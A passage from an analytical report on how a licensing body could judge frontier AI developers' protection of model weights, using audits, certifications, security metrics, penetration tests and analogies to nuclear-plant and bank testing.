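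Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive told clients that the December email contained "falsified claims", that their reports were valid, and that human error had made the spreadsheet public. According to Blasting News, Delve also says that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports and opinions, and that it supplies templates rather than completed evidence. The leaked files were drafts, which would be careless but not fraudulent if auditors then examined each client and replaced the standard text with their own findings. But if auditors signed the drafts almost unchanged, as DeepDelver alleges, the reports were worthless as evidence. No court, regulator or accountancy body appears to have published a finding.

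A reviewer has to allow for rubber-stamp audits whether or not these allegations are true. The number of dishonest auditors matters less than which developers hire them. In a hypothetical case, honest auditors pass 95% of developers with adequate security and 40% of those without, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 2.4. If half of the developers with inadequate security go to an auditor who passes everyone, 70% of that group will pass, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. The reviewer could restore it to 2.4 by appointing the auditors, even without knowing which certificates were false.

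### Breaches at certified companies

LiteLLM is a program that lets other software use many companies' AI models through one interface. In March 2026 attackers published versions of it containing code that stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. According to press reports, the company behind LiteLLM had obtained SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates through Delve. Its chief executive, Dholakia, has since announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* a "recertification" for both standards through Vanta, one of Delve's competitors, and a search for independent auditors.

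There is no evidence that a poor audit led to the attack. An honest auditor might have found nothing wrong, because SOC 2 does not require a company to be able to stop every attack on the software it distributes. The case shows that a company can hold certificates and still be seriously compromised, but a much older case shows this more clearly because nobody disputes that its certificate was genuine.

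In September 2013 the American retailer Target obtained a certificate of compliance with the payment card industry's security standard. In November, intruders used a refrigeration contractor's stolen password to enter its network, installed malware on its tills and took about 40 million card numbers. The card industry has tended to argue that a breached company must have stopped complying. A Visa executive claimed in 2009 that nobody had yet found a company to be compliant at the time of a breach. But investigators who search hard enough will nearly always find some lapse, so this defence makes the standard impossible to refute, much as Herley warned. It also doesn't help a reviewer, who has to rely on the certificate before anyone knows about the lapse.

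To judge how much certificates are worth, a reviewer would need to compare breach rates at companies with and without them. A few breaches at certified companies are not enough evidence, because companies without certificates suffer breaches too. The British government, for example, has reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The controls may account for part of that difference, but careful companies are also more likely to apply for the certificate, and they would probably have made fewer claims anyway.

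Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, used separate data on site safety to study websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to the seal being easy to get and dubious sites having more to gain from it.

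To separate the effect of certification from selection, researchers would need to compare similar companies whose certification depended on something other than their own choice, such as a new law that required it only for companies above a certain size. Few such studies exist for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Breach counts can also mislead, because a certified company may be better at noticing intruders and so report more breaches.

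While certification is voluntary, a certificate can be informative even if it has no effect on security, provided that careful developers get certificates and careless ones don't. Once a licence requires certification, careless developers will get certificates too, and certificates will be much less informative. A correlation between certification and security measured among volunteers would therefore overstate how informative the same certificate would be to a licensing body.

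### What AI developers attest

Leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, list SOC 2 and ISO certificates on public web pages called trust centres. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covers the developers' wider controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. A listed certificate alone therefore does not show whether an auditor examined weight storage.

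The most specific claims about weights come from developers. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had introduced stronger defences against the theft of its model weights. The defences were meant to stop criminal groups and similar attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This announcement is closer to what a reviewer needs than a SOC 2 opinion because it identifies both the asset and the attackers, but it is the developer's own judgement.

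An internal audit department could provide something in between. Its staff work for the company or for a contractor it hires, but they report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model's behaviour, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. Weight protection falls under the second kind, and they point out that controls on the model's behaviour do not stop someone from copying the weights.

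Internal auditors can see more than most outsiders, potentially including code, logs and infrastructure, and they could check the controls continuously instead of once a year. Gomez and colleagues also suggest ways to limit what this access exposes, such as giving auditors different levels of access or having them work in a secure room. However, internal auditors are less independent, because reporting that the weights are unsafe may delay a project the company's future depends on. A reviewer could reasonably treat a critical internal audit as strong evidence and a favourable one as weak evidence.

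### What the new rules add

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring an outside audit that covers weights. From 2028, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. Each developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied.

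The Act deals with some of the problems described above. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to see all the material it reasonably needs, unredacted, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor's report must explain its methods and what kinds of information the auditor reviewed, which would help a reader judge how thorough the audit was.

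But the developer still chooses the auditor and writes much of the standard. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, which mostly means following a framework the developer wrote, so a developer that promised little about weight security could pass easily. The Act doesn't specify a class of attacker, and it refers only to "unreleased" weights without defining the word. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use online but cannot download, though a developer could argue otherwise.

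Illinois will see less than the auditor, because the developer sends the state a redacted report. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, but must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can. The details of weight security are an obvious candidate for removal, and Illinois would then have to rely on the auditor's verdict.

Before the Act passed, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Representative Daniel Didech, a sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accountancy firms could already do the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. They may both be right. Accountancy firms know how to test whether a company follows its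 own rules, but without a common standard, two developers could both pass with very different levels of weight security.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, has a similar clause on unreleased weights but does not require an outside audit. A separate California bill, AB 1405, provides for a public register of AI auditors. Reviewers could use the register to identify an auditor, and it could make misconduct easier to report. It would not show that any auditor had examined a developer's weight security or was competent to do so.

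The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. In the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), one commitment is to monitor what models can do in areas including cybersecurity, and another is to ensure that models do not hack into other systems. Neither concerns people stealing the models, and none of the four commitments mentions weights.

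The companies later agreed to hire the external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor's task is to monitor "model safety". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The signatories could include weight security in their standards, but a reviewer should not assume that they have.

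New certificates for AI raise the same problem. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched one in October 2026, which they described as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. A company that uses AI may well want such a review, but a licensing body would first need to check whether "business risk" includes the theft of a developer's weights.

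### A summary or the full report

A reviewer dissatisfied with a summary could ask for the full report. How much this would help depends on what the summary leaves out. The table gives invented figures for 100 developers with adequate security and 100 without, all examined by honest auditors. In this example, the reviewer initially considers adequate and inadequate security equally likely.

| What the reviewer learns | Adequate developers that qualify | Inadequate developers that qualify | Likelihood ratio | Probability that security is adequate |
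|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer passed | 95 | 40 | 2.4 | 70% |
| It passed, and the audit covered every copy of the weights | 80 | 15 | 5.3 | 84% |
| The same, and the auditor found no serious exceptions | 76 | 10 | 7.6 | 88% |

In this example, most of the improvement comes from knowing the scope, which can be stated in one sentence that a thief would learn very little from. The reviewer could learn about exceptions from the full report, but that report also contains the system description and the list of controls. According to DeepDelver, the draft reports in the Delve leak included network diagrams, and each client was supposed to supply a chart of key staff. A leaked report from a frontier developer could therefore expose part of what the architecture file contains.

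The reviewer could get nearly all of the same benefit by asking the auditor to state briefly in the summary which systems and dates the audit covered, which controls on the weights failed, and whether the auditor has retested them. The reviewer would have to trust the auditor to describe the failures fairly, so it makes sense for the reviewer to appoint the auditor and read a few full reports on the developer's premises as a check. As with a trial by ordinary testers, neither the summary nor the full report would do much to support a claim of SL5.

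## Measurements of how well controls work

A reviewer can learn from an auditor's opinion whether a developer met certain criteria, but not how quickly its staff would notice someone copying the weights. The reviewer could ask the developer for figures on that. Companies collect many security figures, but most don't measure how well controls work.

### Coverage, activity and performance

A coverage figure is the share of machines, accounts or people that a control applies to, such as the share of accounts that require a physical security key. An activity figure counts work, such as alerts handled or training finished. A performance figure measures how well a control worked in a test, such as the share of planted intrusions that staff detected and how long detection took.

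High coverage can still leave the weights exposed. If a developer has 5,000 accounts and 98% require a key, 100 do not, and one of those may belong to an administrator who can read the weights. The coverage figure is also too high if the developer leaves exempted machines or people out of the count. When Anthropic described its new defences against weight theft in May 2025, it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. A reviewer should ask how many exceptions there are and whether any affect the weights.

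Activity figures are harder to interpret because a rise could be good or bad. If staff handle twice as many alerts as last year, they may be working harder, attacks may have doubled, or someone may have adjusted the alarms badly. Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5% to 10% it had expected to need. That is some evidence of effort, but a developer with badly designed systems might need more security staff than one with good systems.

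Performance figures come closest to an outcome, because they measure whether the defences stopped somebody who attempted part of a theft. But a developer can calculate a true detection rate only from planted intrusions, because nobody knows how many real ones went unnoticed. The average time to detect real intruders also leaves out those nobody noticed. If ten real intruders enter a network, and staff find six after two days each but nobody ever finds the other four, the developer would report an average of two days. If testers had planted all ten, they could report that staff caught six and missed four.

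A small number of tests leaves a lot of doubt about how often staff miss thefts. Staff who miss 14% of simulated thefts would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 20 in a trial. To rule out a miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 detections in a row. No number of tests helps with attacks that the tests don't imitate. If 30% of developers with inadequate security would detect every simulated theft but are vulnerable to other kinds of attack, the likelihood ratio of a perfect score can't exceed 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3.

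### Four metrics for model weights

Many security metrics describe a whole company, but a reviewer of weight security could ask for some that concern the weights directly, such as these four.

| Metric | Definition | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-copy access | Share of identities that can read all the weights | People and programs that can read a full copy without anyone else's approval | All people and programs with an active account |
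| Silent outbound rate | Highest speed at which data can leave the protected area without an alarm | Bits sent in the fastest test that set off no alarm | Length of that test in seconds |
| Time to revoke access | Average time from an order to cut off an identity until it can no longer read the weights | Total of those times over all tests | Number of tests |
| Detection of simulated copying | Share of test thefts that staff stop in time | Simulated thefts that staff stopped before 5% of a dummy file had left | All simulated thefts that testers began |

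For full-copy access, the reviewer should look at the number of people who have it as well as their share of staff, because hiring 1,000 salespeople would lower the share without making the weights safer. The number can also be misleadingly low. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. A developer with such a system might report that nobody has access on their own, so the reviewer should also ask how many people can request access and how many can approve it.

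Tests of revocation should measure the time until an attempt to read the weights fails on every system, since closing an account doesn't always end sessions that are already open. The reviewer should ask for the longest time as well as the average, because an average of about seven hours could mean that every revocation took about seven hours, or that nine took five minutes and one took three days.

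A detection rate needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate. Staff could catch every simulated theft by treating every large transfer as a theft, but they would soon ignore the alarms or switch them off.

### How much a thief could take in a day

The reviewer can use an outbound rate to estimate how much of the weights a thief would get. Suppose again that the weights fill 2 terabytes, this time behind a hardware cap of 10 megabits per second. Then:

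time to copy = file size ÷ rate = 16 trillion bits ÷ 10 million bits per second = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days

If an alarm goes off after one day and staff cut the connection at once, the thief has about 108 gigabytes, or 5% of the file. That fragment would probably be of little use for running the model. If staff take two more days to react, the loss rises to 16%.

Anthropic put a control of this kind into use in 2025. The control limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights, and blocks suspicious traffic when it detects unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and did not say what rate they allowed. It expected them eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its system. It also said that introducing the limits had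 forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped its staff detect and respond to attacks.

The 5% estimate depends on assumptions that a thief would try to break. If the alarm responds only to traffic above 9 megabits per second, a thief who sends 8 megabits per second would have the whole file in about 23 days without setting it off. A developer can prevent this by tracking the total sent over weeks, which Thiergart and colleagues recommend in addition to the hardware cap. A thief with enough control inside the protected area could also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the file would be half a terabyte, and one day's copying would yield 22% of it.

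Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a low cap is also practical only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the same boundary. They suggest reducing the outputs, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. A developer with many customers might still need a much higher cap, and at 1 gigabit per second, the 2-terabyte file could leave in under four and a half hours.

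Even if all these assumptions hold, the estimate covers only one exit. Thiergart and colleagues would require another, because a developer that needs to send more than the cap allows must carry the data on encrypted physical media. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and encryption protects it only while the thief lacks the key. Anthropic's list of ways to extract data includes the network, employees' devices and third-party services. If one of these gives access to a full copy with no limit on speed, the thief can take 100% of the weights and the 5% figure is irrelevant. Even a perfect measurement of the capped exit can't show whether there is another, so somebody has to read the architecture and check where every copy is and what connects to it.

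### FedRAMP 20x

The US government has begun to replace long written descriptions of security with indicators. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for use by federal agencies. Under its older process, a provider explains in a written plan how it implements controls from the NIST catalogue, and an independent assessor audits them. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) reports that application packages ran to hundreds or thousands of pages and that providers also had to find a federal agency to sponsor them.

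In 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a new path that dropped the need for a sponsor. 20x replaced the control-by-control account with Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP described these as an "abstraction layer" that summarises the expected security capabilities. FedRAMP opened 20x to all cloud providers in June 2026 (*Propelling Change*, 2026).

The checks become stricter from Class A, the entry level, to Class D. Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules, a provider applying for Class C must run at least two automated checks on every indicator and supply six months of results. For Class D, it must run four and supply eighteen months. A recognised assessor must also have examined the service within the previous three months. A new service can get its first certificate without the full history if it can collect the results and agrees to do so. A frontier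 developer with a new cluster would need the same concession, so the reviewer would have the least data before the first training run. Class A is much easier because a provider can base its application on a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report, including any weaknesses that report may have.

The government still sees more than scores, because the application includes an overview of the service, a record of the provider's security decisions and a sample of its regular reports. The pilot version of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* also required the provider to state, for each indicator, which resources it would check, which automated and manual checks it would use, and how often it would run them. In the second pilot, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A reader would learn a fair amount about the defences from these documents, though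 probably less than from the old plan.

Many of the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) are closer to measures of activity than of performance, although AWS describes each one as a "measurable, concrete security outcome". The indicator on network traffic requires a provider to review persistently whether its machines are "appropriately configured" to limit what enters and leaves. A provider could check its outbound limit every hour and still set it far too high. Another indicator requires providers to review and demonstrate executives' support for security. The requirement to disable or secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity is closer to a measure of performance, because a tester could imitate the suspicious activity and time the response. A licensing body that copied FedRAMP's method would therefore have to add thresholds, such as a maximum outbound rate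 for a given size of model.

The results so far mostly cover adoption and speed. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, obtained the first Class C certificate under the full rules in autumn 2026. Seven services had Class A certificates by early November, OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C certificate from the pilot, and nearly 100 products, including some of Anthropic's, were in process. *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that FedRAMP's average review time had fallen from a year to under 30 days, but FedRAMP's director attributed the drop to moving more staff to reviews. In May, FedTech found that most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x application.

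Nobody appears to have compared breaches at services approved through 20x with breaches at services approved through the older process. 20x also has no track record at the highest level, for which FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026) reported plans for a pilot in fiscal year 2027. The certificates cover services that federal agencies use, which may not include the clusters where a developer trains its models.

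### What insurance claims and security ratings predict

Some companies rate other organisations' security without their cooperation. Bitsight, for example, gives ratings from 250 to 900 based on what it can observe from outside, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Bitsight's evidence includes how quickly an organisation repairs its public servers and whether its machines are sending traffic typical of an infection.

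Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, tested these ratings against its own records of cyber incidents from 2018 to 2021. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study* reports that, in a sample of 365,000 organisations, those with poor ratings were more likely to have an incident. The overall rating and 13 of its components had statistically significant correlations with incidents. In a sample this large, even a tiny effect would be significant. For example, if the organisations were split into two equal groups, the difference between incident rates of 1.0% and 1.1% would be statistically significant.

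Companies that sell security ratings advertise much larger effects. SecurityScorecard, a competitor of Bitsight, has claimed that companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those it grades A. That figure compares only the highest and lowest grades, so it doesn't help a reviewer choose between two frontier developers that would both probably get an A or a B.

Marsh McLennan also compared insurance claims with companies' answers to questionnaires about their controls, in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Companies that hardened their systems, for example by removing unnecessary software and unsafe settings, were over five times less likely to have an incident. Those that required multifactor authentication for all remote logins, administrator access and access to sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely, and requiring it for only some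 of these seemed to help little. The companies reported their own controls, and careful companies may have been safer for other reasons.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) found that measurements taken from outside an organisation can predict breaches quite well. Its model, trained on 258 features of organisations' networks and more than 1,000 reported incidents, identified 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If 1% of organisations have an incident in a given year, about 8% of those flagged would have one, because the false alarms come from the much larger group without incidents.

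Most of these findings come from people with a commercial interest in them. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell ratings, Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, and some of Liu's co-authors founded a company that sold similar predictions. The findings may still be true, and Marsh McLennan's clients would lose money if it misjudged their risks badly. But a reviewer should give more weight to a test on data the seller has never seen.

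The findings may also not apply well to theft by a state. According to Bitsight, Marsh McLennan counted an attack only if it led to an insurance notification or claim. If a spy copied the weights and nobody noticed, the developer would appear in the data as a company without an incident. Outside measurements also can't cover an isolated network, where a developer aiming for SL5 would keep its weights.

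The best argument for using such data is that states often use ordinary methods too, such as phishing and exploiting unpatched software, so a developer that is good at stopping criminals will also stop some state attempts. But criminals usually want money and can move on to an easier victim, which may explain some of the benefit that insurers observe. That part of the benefit would not protect a developer against a state that wants its weights in particular. Such a state has to keep trying, and a control that stops its first method may only delay it.

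A bad rating of a developer's public systems is more informative than a good one. If the systems are so poorly maintained that criminals would probably get in, an intelligence agency could use the same weaknesses, and the reviewer should find out whether those weaknesses lead to the weights. A good rating raises the probability that the developer can stop criminals, but it should barely change a reviewer's belief in a claim of SL4 or SL5.

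### How developers could game the metrics

Once approval depends on a number, a developer has an incentive to improve that number in the easiest way, which may not make the weights more secure. English ambulance services had this problem in the early 2000s, when the government expected crews to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a suspicious cluster of recorded times just under eight minutes. Services also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they classed as life-threatening.

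A developer could do much the same with the metrics for weights. It could measure the time taken to revoke access only from when a request reaches the right team, or exclude accounts from the total by classifying them as exceptions. It could warn staff that a test was coming. If it knew the name of the dummy file, it could write an alarm that recognised only that file, which would catch every simulated theft but miss any real theft.

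The reviewer can make this harder by writing the definitions, including what starts and stops each clock, and by having an assessor collect the raw logs. FedRAMP 20x's requirement for six months of results also helps, since a developer would find it harder to hide weak controls for months than for one day. But the provider sets up its own automated checks, and a badly designed check can pass every day for six months without measuring anything important.

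Surprise measurements are probably a better remedy. Suppose the reviewer publishes a list of 40 metrics, and an assessor arrives at short notice and measures five of them at random. If the developer has neglected eight of the 40, the assessor has a 69% chance of measuring at least one of those eight. If it has neglected only one, the chance is 12.5% per visit, or about 41% over four independent visits. The assessor should therefore measure the most important items every time, such as access to a full copy, and choose the rest at random. The testers should also vary the dummy file, the speed of copying and the route, so that the easiest way to do well is to detect theft in general.

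This requires the developer to be ready to measure all 40 items at any time, and a revocation test could interrupt a training run if it cuts off the wrong program. The assessor also needs direct access to logs and systems, so the reviewer no longer relies only on numbers the developer sends. Full adversary exercises go further, because the testers choose their own way in.

### What a low score gives away

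A thief can use a low score on a useful metric to decide where to attack. If staff detect 95% of fast simulated thefts but only 40% of slow ones, a thief who sees the results knows to copy slowly. The silent outbound rate would help a thief even more directly, because it is the speed to stay below.

Continuous reporting can make a leak worse, because a thief with access to a live feed could wait until detection falls, such as during a week when the developer moves its logs to a new system. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) allow providers to share their evidence through a platform they choose, subject to FedRAMP's rules on access. This is convenient when many agencies need the evidence, but every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak.

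A licensing body has fewer readers and could manage with less detail. An assessor could inspect the exact figures on the developer's premises and report only whether they meet a threshold, such as whether staff would stop a network theft before 5% of the weights had left. That report would not reveal a decline from 1% to 4.9%, so the assessor should also report whether each result has improved or worsened since the last visit.

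## Penetration tests and adversary exercises

Even if every control scores well when assessed alone, a thief may still find a way to the weights through gaps between them. In a penetration test or an adversary exercise, testers look for those gaps. Reviewers would most like to read that the testers could not get the weights, but the value of that result depends on the test's scope, its length and the access the testers started with. The result could come from a week spent probing the company's website, or from three months' work by a team that started with an administrator's password.

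### What "no access to weights" can mean

A test goes through roughly eight steps, and a choice at any of them can empty the result of meaning.

| Step | What happens | How "no access to weights" could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developer and testers agree which systems to attack | Nobody attacked the cluster that holds the weights |
| Rules | They agree which methods the testers may use | The testers could not deceive staff or enter buildings |
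| Starting access | The testers begin outside, or with an account or machine inside | They spent all their time trying to get in |
| Attack | The testers pursue agreed targets while staff respond | Staff knew about the test and were unusually alert |
| Findings | The testers record what worked and what failed | They were one step from the weights when time ran out |
| Repair | The developer fixes the flaws | The developer fixed only the easy ones |
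| Retest | The testers try again | They repeated the old attack but not variations on it |
| Summary | Someone condenses the report for outsiders | The summary omits all of the above |

The testers also need a definition of success. They should not copy the real weights, because that would create another copy to protect, so they would normally try to steal a dummy file. If they can read the file but can't get it past the limit on outbound data, the theft has failed, but only because that limit was the one defence still working. A reviewer should therefore ask how far the testers got as well as whether they succeeded.

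Starting access probably matters most. For an attacker who begins outside:

chance of theft = chance of getting inside × chance of reaching the weights from there

Suppose, with invented figures, that commercial testers have a 20% chance of getting inside in the time allowed, and a 50% chance of reaching the weights once they are in. They will fail 90% of the time. An intelligence service with a 95% chance of getting inside and the same 50% chance of then reaching the weights would succeed nearly half the time. A test that starts inside skips the step where testers differ most from a state.

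Assurances about fixing the vulnerabilities found in a test deserve more suspicion than they usually get. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined cybersecurity tests of American weapons in 2018, it found one programme that had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from its previous assessment. A summary saying that the developer "has a plan to address all findings" could still have been true of that programme.

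### How much a failed attack shows

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest value of *p* for which this is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attack fails three times in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 63%, so the failures don't rule out that it would work more often than not. The bound falls to 26% after 10 failures and 5% after 59, but few developers will ever pay for 59 serious attempts.

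These figures are also too favorable to the developer, because real attempts are not independent. One team usually makes all of them, with the same tools and habits. If nobody on the team knows how to exploit a certain type of storage server, ten attempts will miss it for the same reason. In the worst case, ten attempts provide no more evidence than one, for which the bound is 95%.

Ten failed attempts can be strong or weak evidence of adequate security, depending on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt succeeds 5% of the time against developers with adequate security and 40% of the time against the rest. If attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 60% for an adequate developer and 0.6% for an inadequate one, a likelihood ratio of about 99. Now suppose that half of the inadequate developers have only weaknesses that this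 team would never find. The chance that all ten fail is then about 50% for an inadequate developer, and the ratio drops to 1.2. The reviewer can't tell which case applies from the number of attempts, but could learn something from how much the attempts differed.

A thief also chooses when to attack and learns from each failure. If a flaw in widely used software exposes a developer for one week in the year, a twelve-week test has about a 23% chance of overlapping with that week, while a patient thief can watch all year.

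A successful break-in is much easier to interpret than a failed one. In the first version of the example, one success would lower the probability of adequate security from 50% to 11%, whereas one failure would raise it only to 61%. A success also counts against any claim that the security would hold against stronger attackers. If three consultants can take the dummy file in a month, an intelligence service can too. The GAO described one test in which two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it.

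### Mock attacks on American nuclear plants

The longest public record of such evidence comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants and tests their guards with mock assaults called force-on-force exercises. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency knows of no other federal regulator that does this at private sites. The mock attackers try to reach safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. They have the numbers, weapons and tactics of the "design-basis threat", the attacker that the plant must be able to defeat. This threat serves the same purpose as one of RAND's attacker classes.

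The totals are public. The 2025 totals are in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, and the earlier totals are in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Exercises | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
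| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An exercise is ineffective if the guards failed to protect the chosen set of equipment, marginal if the attackers reached part of it, and indeterminate if an anomaly, such as a serious mistake by the referees, spoiled the exercise. The NRC cancelled three exercises in 2025, two because of bad weather and one because government funding had lapsed.

Attackers clearly won 3 of the 106 exercises, or about 3%. If all the exercises were alike, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 7%. This is decent evidence that the industry as a whole can usually defeat the attacker that the NRC has in mind. The record in the 1990s was far worse. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand.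 Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, puts today's failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants a year. That is higher than 3% partly because it counts plants rather than exercises, and each inspection in these years normally had two exercises. The two ineffective exercises in 2025 would be 11% of that year's 18 inspections if they happened at different sites.

The totals are much less informative about a single plant. For a plant that won both of its exercises, the upper bound on the chance of losing one is 78%. An outsider also can't tell whether every plant has a 3% chance of losing, or a tenth of them have a 30% chance and the rest none, because the NRC withholds the part of the report that details each failure. All eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025 led to "green" findings, the grade for very low security significance, so a reader who saw only the colour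 couldn't tell that the guards had failed.

The totals cover only physical assaults. The NRC's separate cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. This is a reason not to treat a good result in one kind of test as evidence about what another kind would find.

Nuclear plants are told about mock attacks in advance, so the results show how guards perform when they have had time to prepare. The GAO (2006), in *Nuclear Power Plants*, reported that the NRC gave 8 to 12 weeks' notice, and that the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed window opened. At one site, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have told the guards which targets to protect that evening. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* explains that plants need notice to arrange a second set of guards, so that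 one set can take part while the other protects the site.

Another limit, which the GAO noticed, is that an exercise ends when the guards stop the attackers, so a plant with a strong outer defence may never have its inner one tested. A test of model weight security would likewise leave the inner defences untested if the testers stopped after failing to get past the login page.

In one case the GAO described, a bad inspection result led a plant to improve its security. Some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in all three scenarios, and in two of them they reached their targets, although the referees could not be sure whether the guards had "killed" them first. The NRC could not validate the plant's strategy. It required new equipment at once and kept inspectors on site until the equipment was in place. The owner told the GAO that it spent $37 million on security over the next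 six months, and the plant then passed a second inspection.

### What the NRC sees, and what it is giving up

The regulator sees almost everything, not just the table of totals that outsiders get. As the NRC describes the current procedure, its inspectors spend a week at the plant before the exercise. They tour it, study the written strategy and rehearse attacks on a tabletop, then design scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they think they have found. Members of the US special operations forces advise them. The plant receives the scenarios so that it can prepare the exercise, and has two weeks to object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design-basis threat. The inspectors then return to watch the attack.

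The NRC is a poor precedent for judging security from outcomes alone. The attacks in its exercises are hard because the people who design them have read the security plans. But NRC staff report that the exercises also reveal weaknesses not readily visible in those plans, which a reviewer who had the plans and no test would miss.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to give plants a larger part in writing the scenarios and to describe the outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the NRC should move to observing a single exercise that the plant conducts itself after the current three-year cycle. The case for this is that security has matured and the exercises are expensive. The commissioners also told staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines.

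Lyman objects that a plant which runs its own test has many opportunities to bias the result. He quotes the former head of the NRC's testing programme, who dismissed a similar proposal before 2001 as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". The worry seems justified, because exercises run by plants lack the safeguards of the NRC's own. The NRC now writes the scenarios for its exercises, supplies the laser equipment that registers hits, and uses an independent attacking team, though the industry manages that team. If plants start to win every time in tests they run themselves, an outsider will not know whether the guards have improved or the tests have become easier. A licensing body for AI could let developers organise tests, but it should choose the targets and the starting access itself.

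### Covert tests of European banks

European rules for banks are stricter about keeping tests a surprise. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, requires selected financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", which is effectively an adversary exercise. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how these tests work and follows TIBER-EU, an older framework that European central banks developed for such tests.

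The test has a code name, and only a small control team inside the bank, its senior management, the testers, an intelligence firm and the supervising authority should know about it. The intelligence firm works out who might attack the bank and what they could find out, including passwords for sale and details that staff have posted online. The control team then chooses at least three scenarios. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, trying to capture "flags", agreed targets that prove how far they got. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next layer. Leg-ups solve the problem that the GAO saw at nuclear plants. If staff notice the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing that it is a test.

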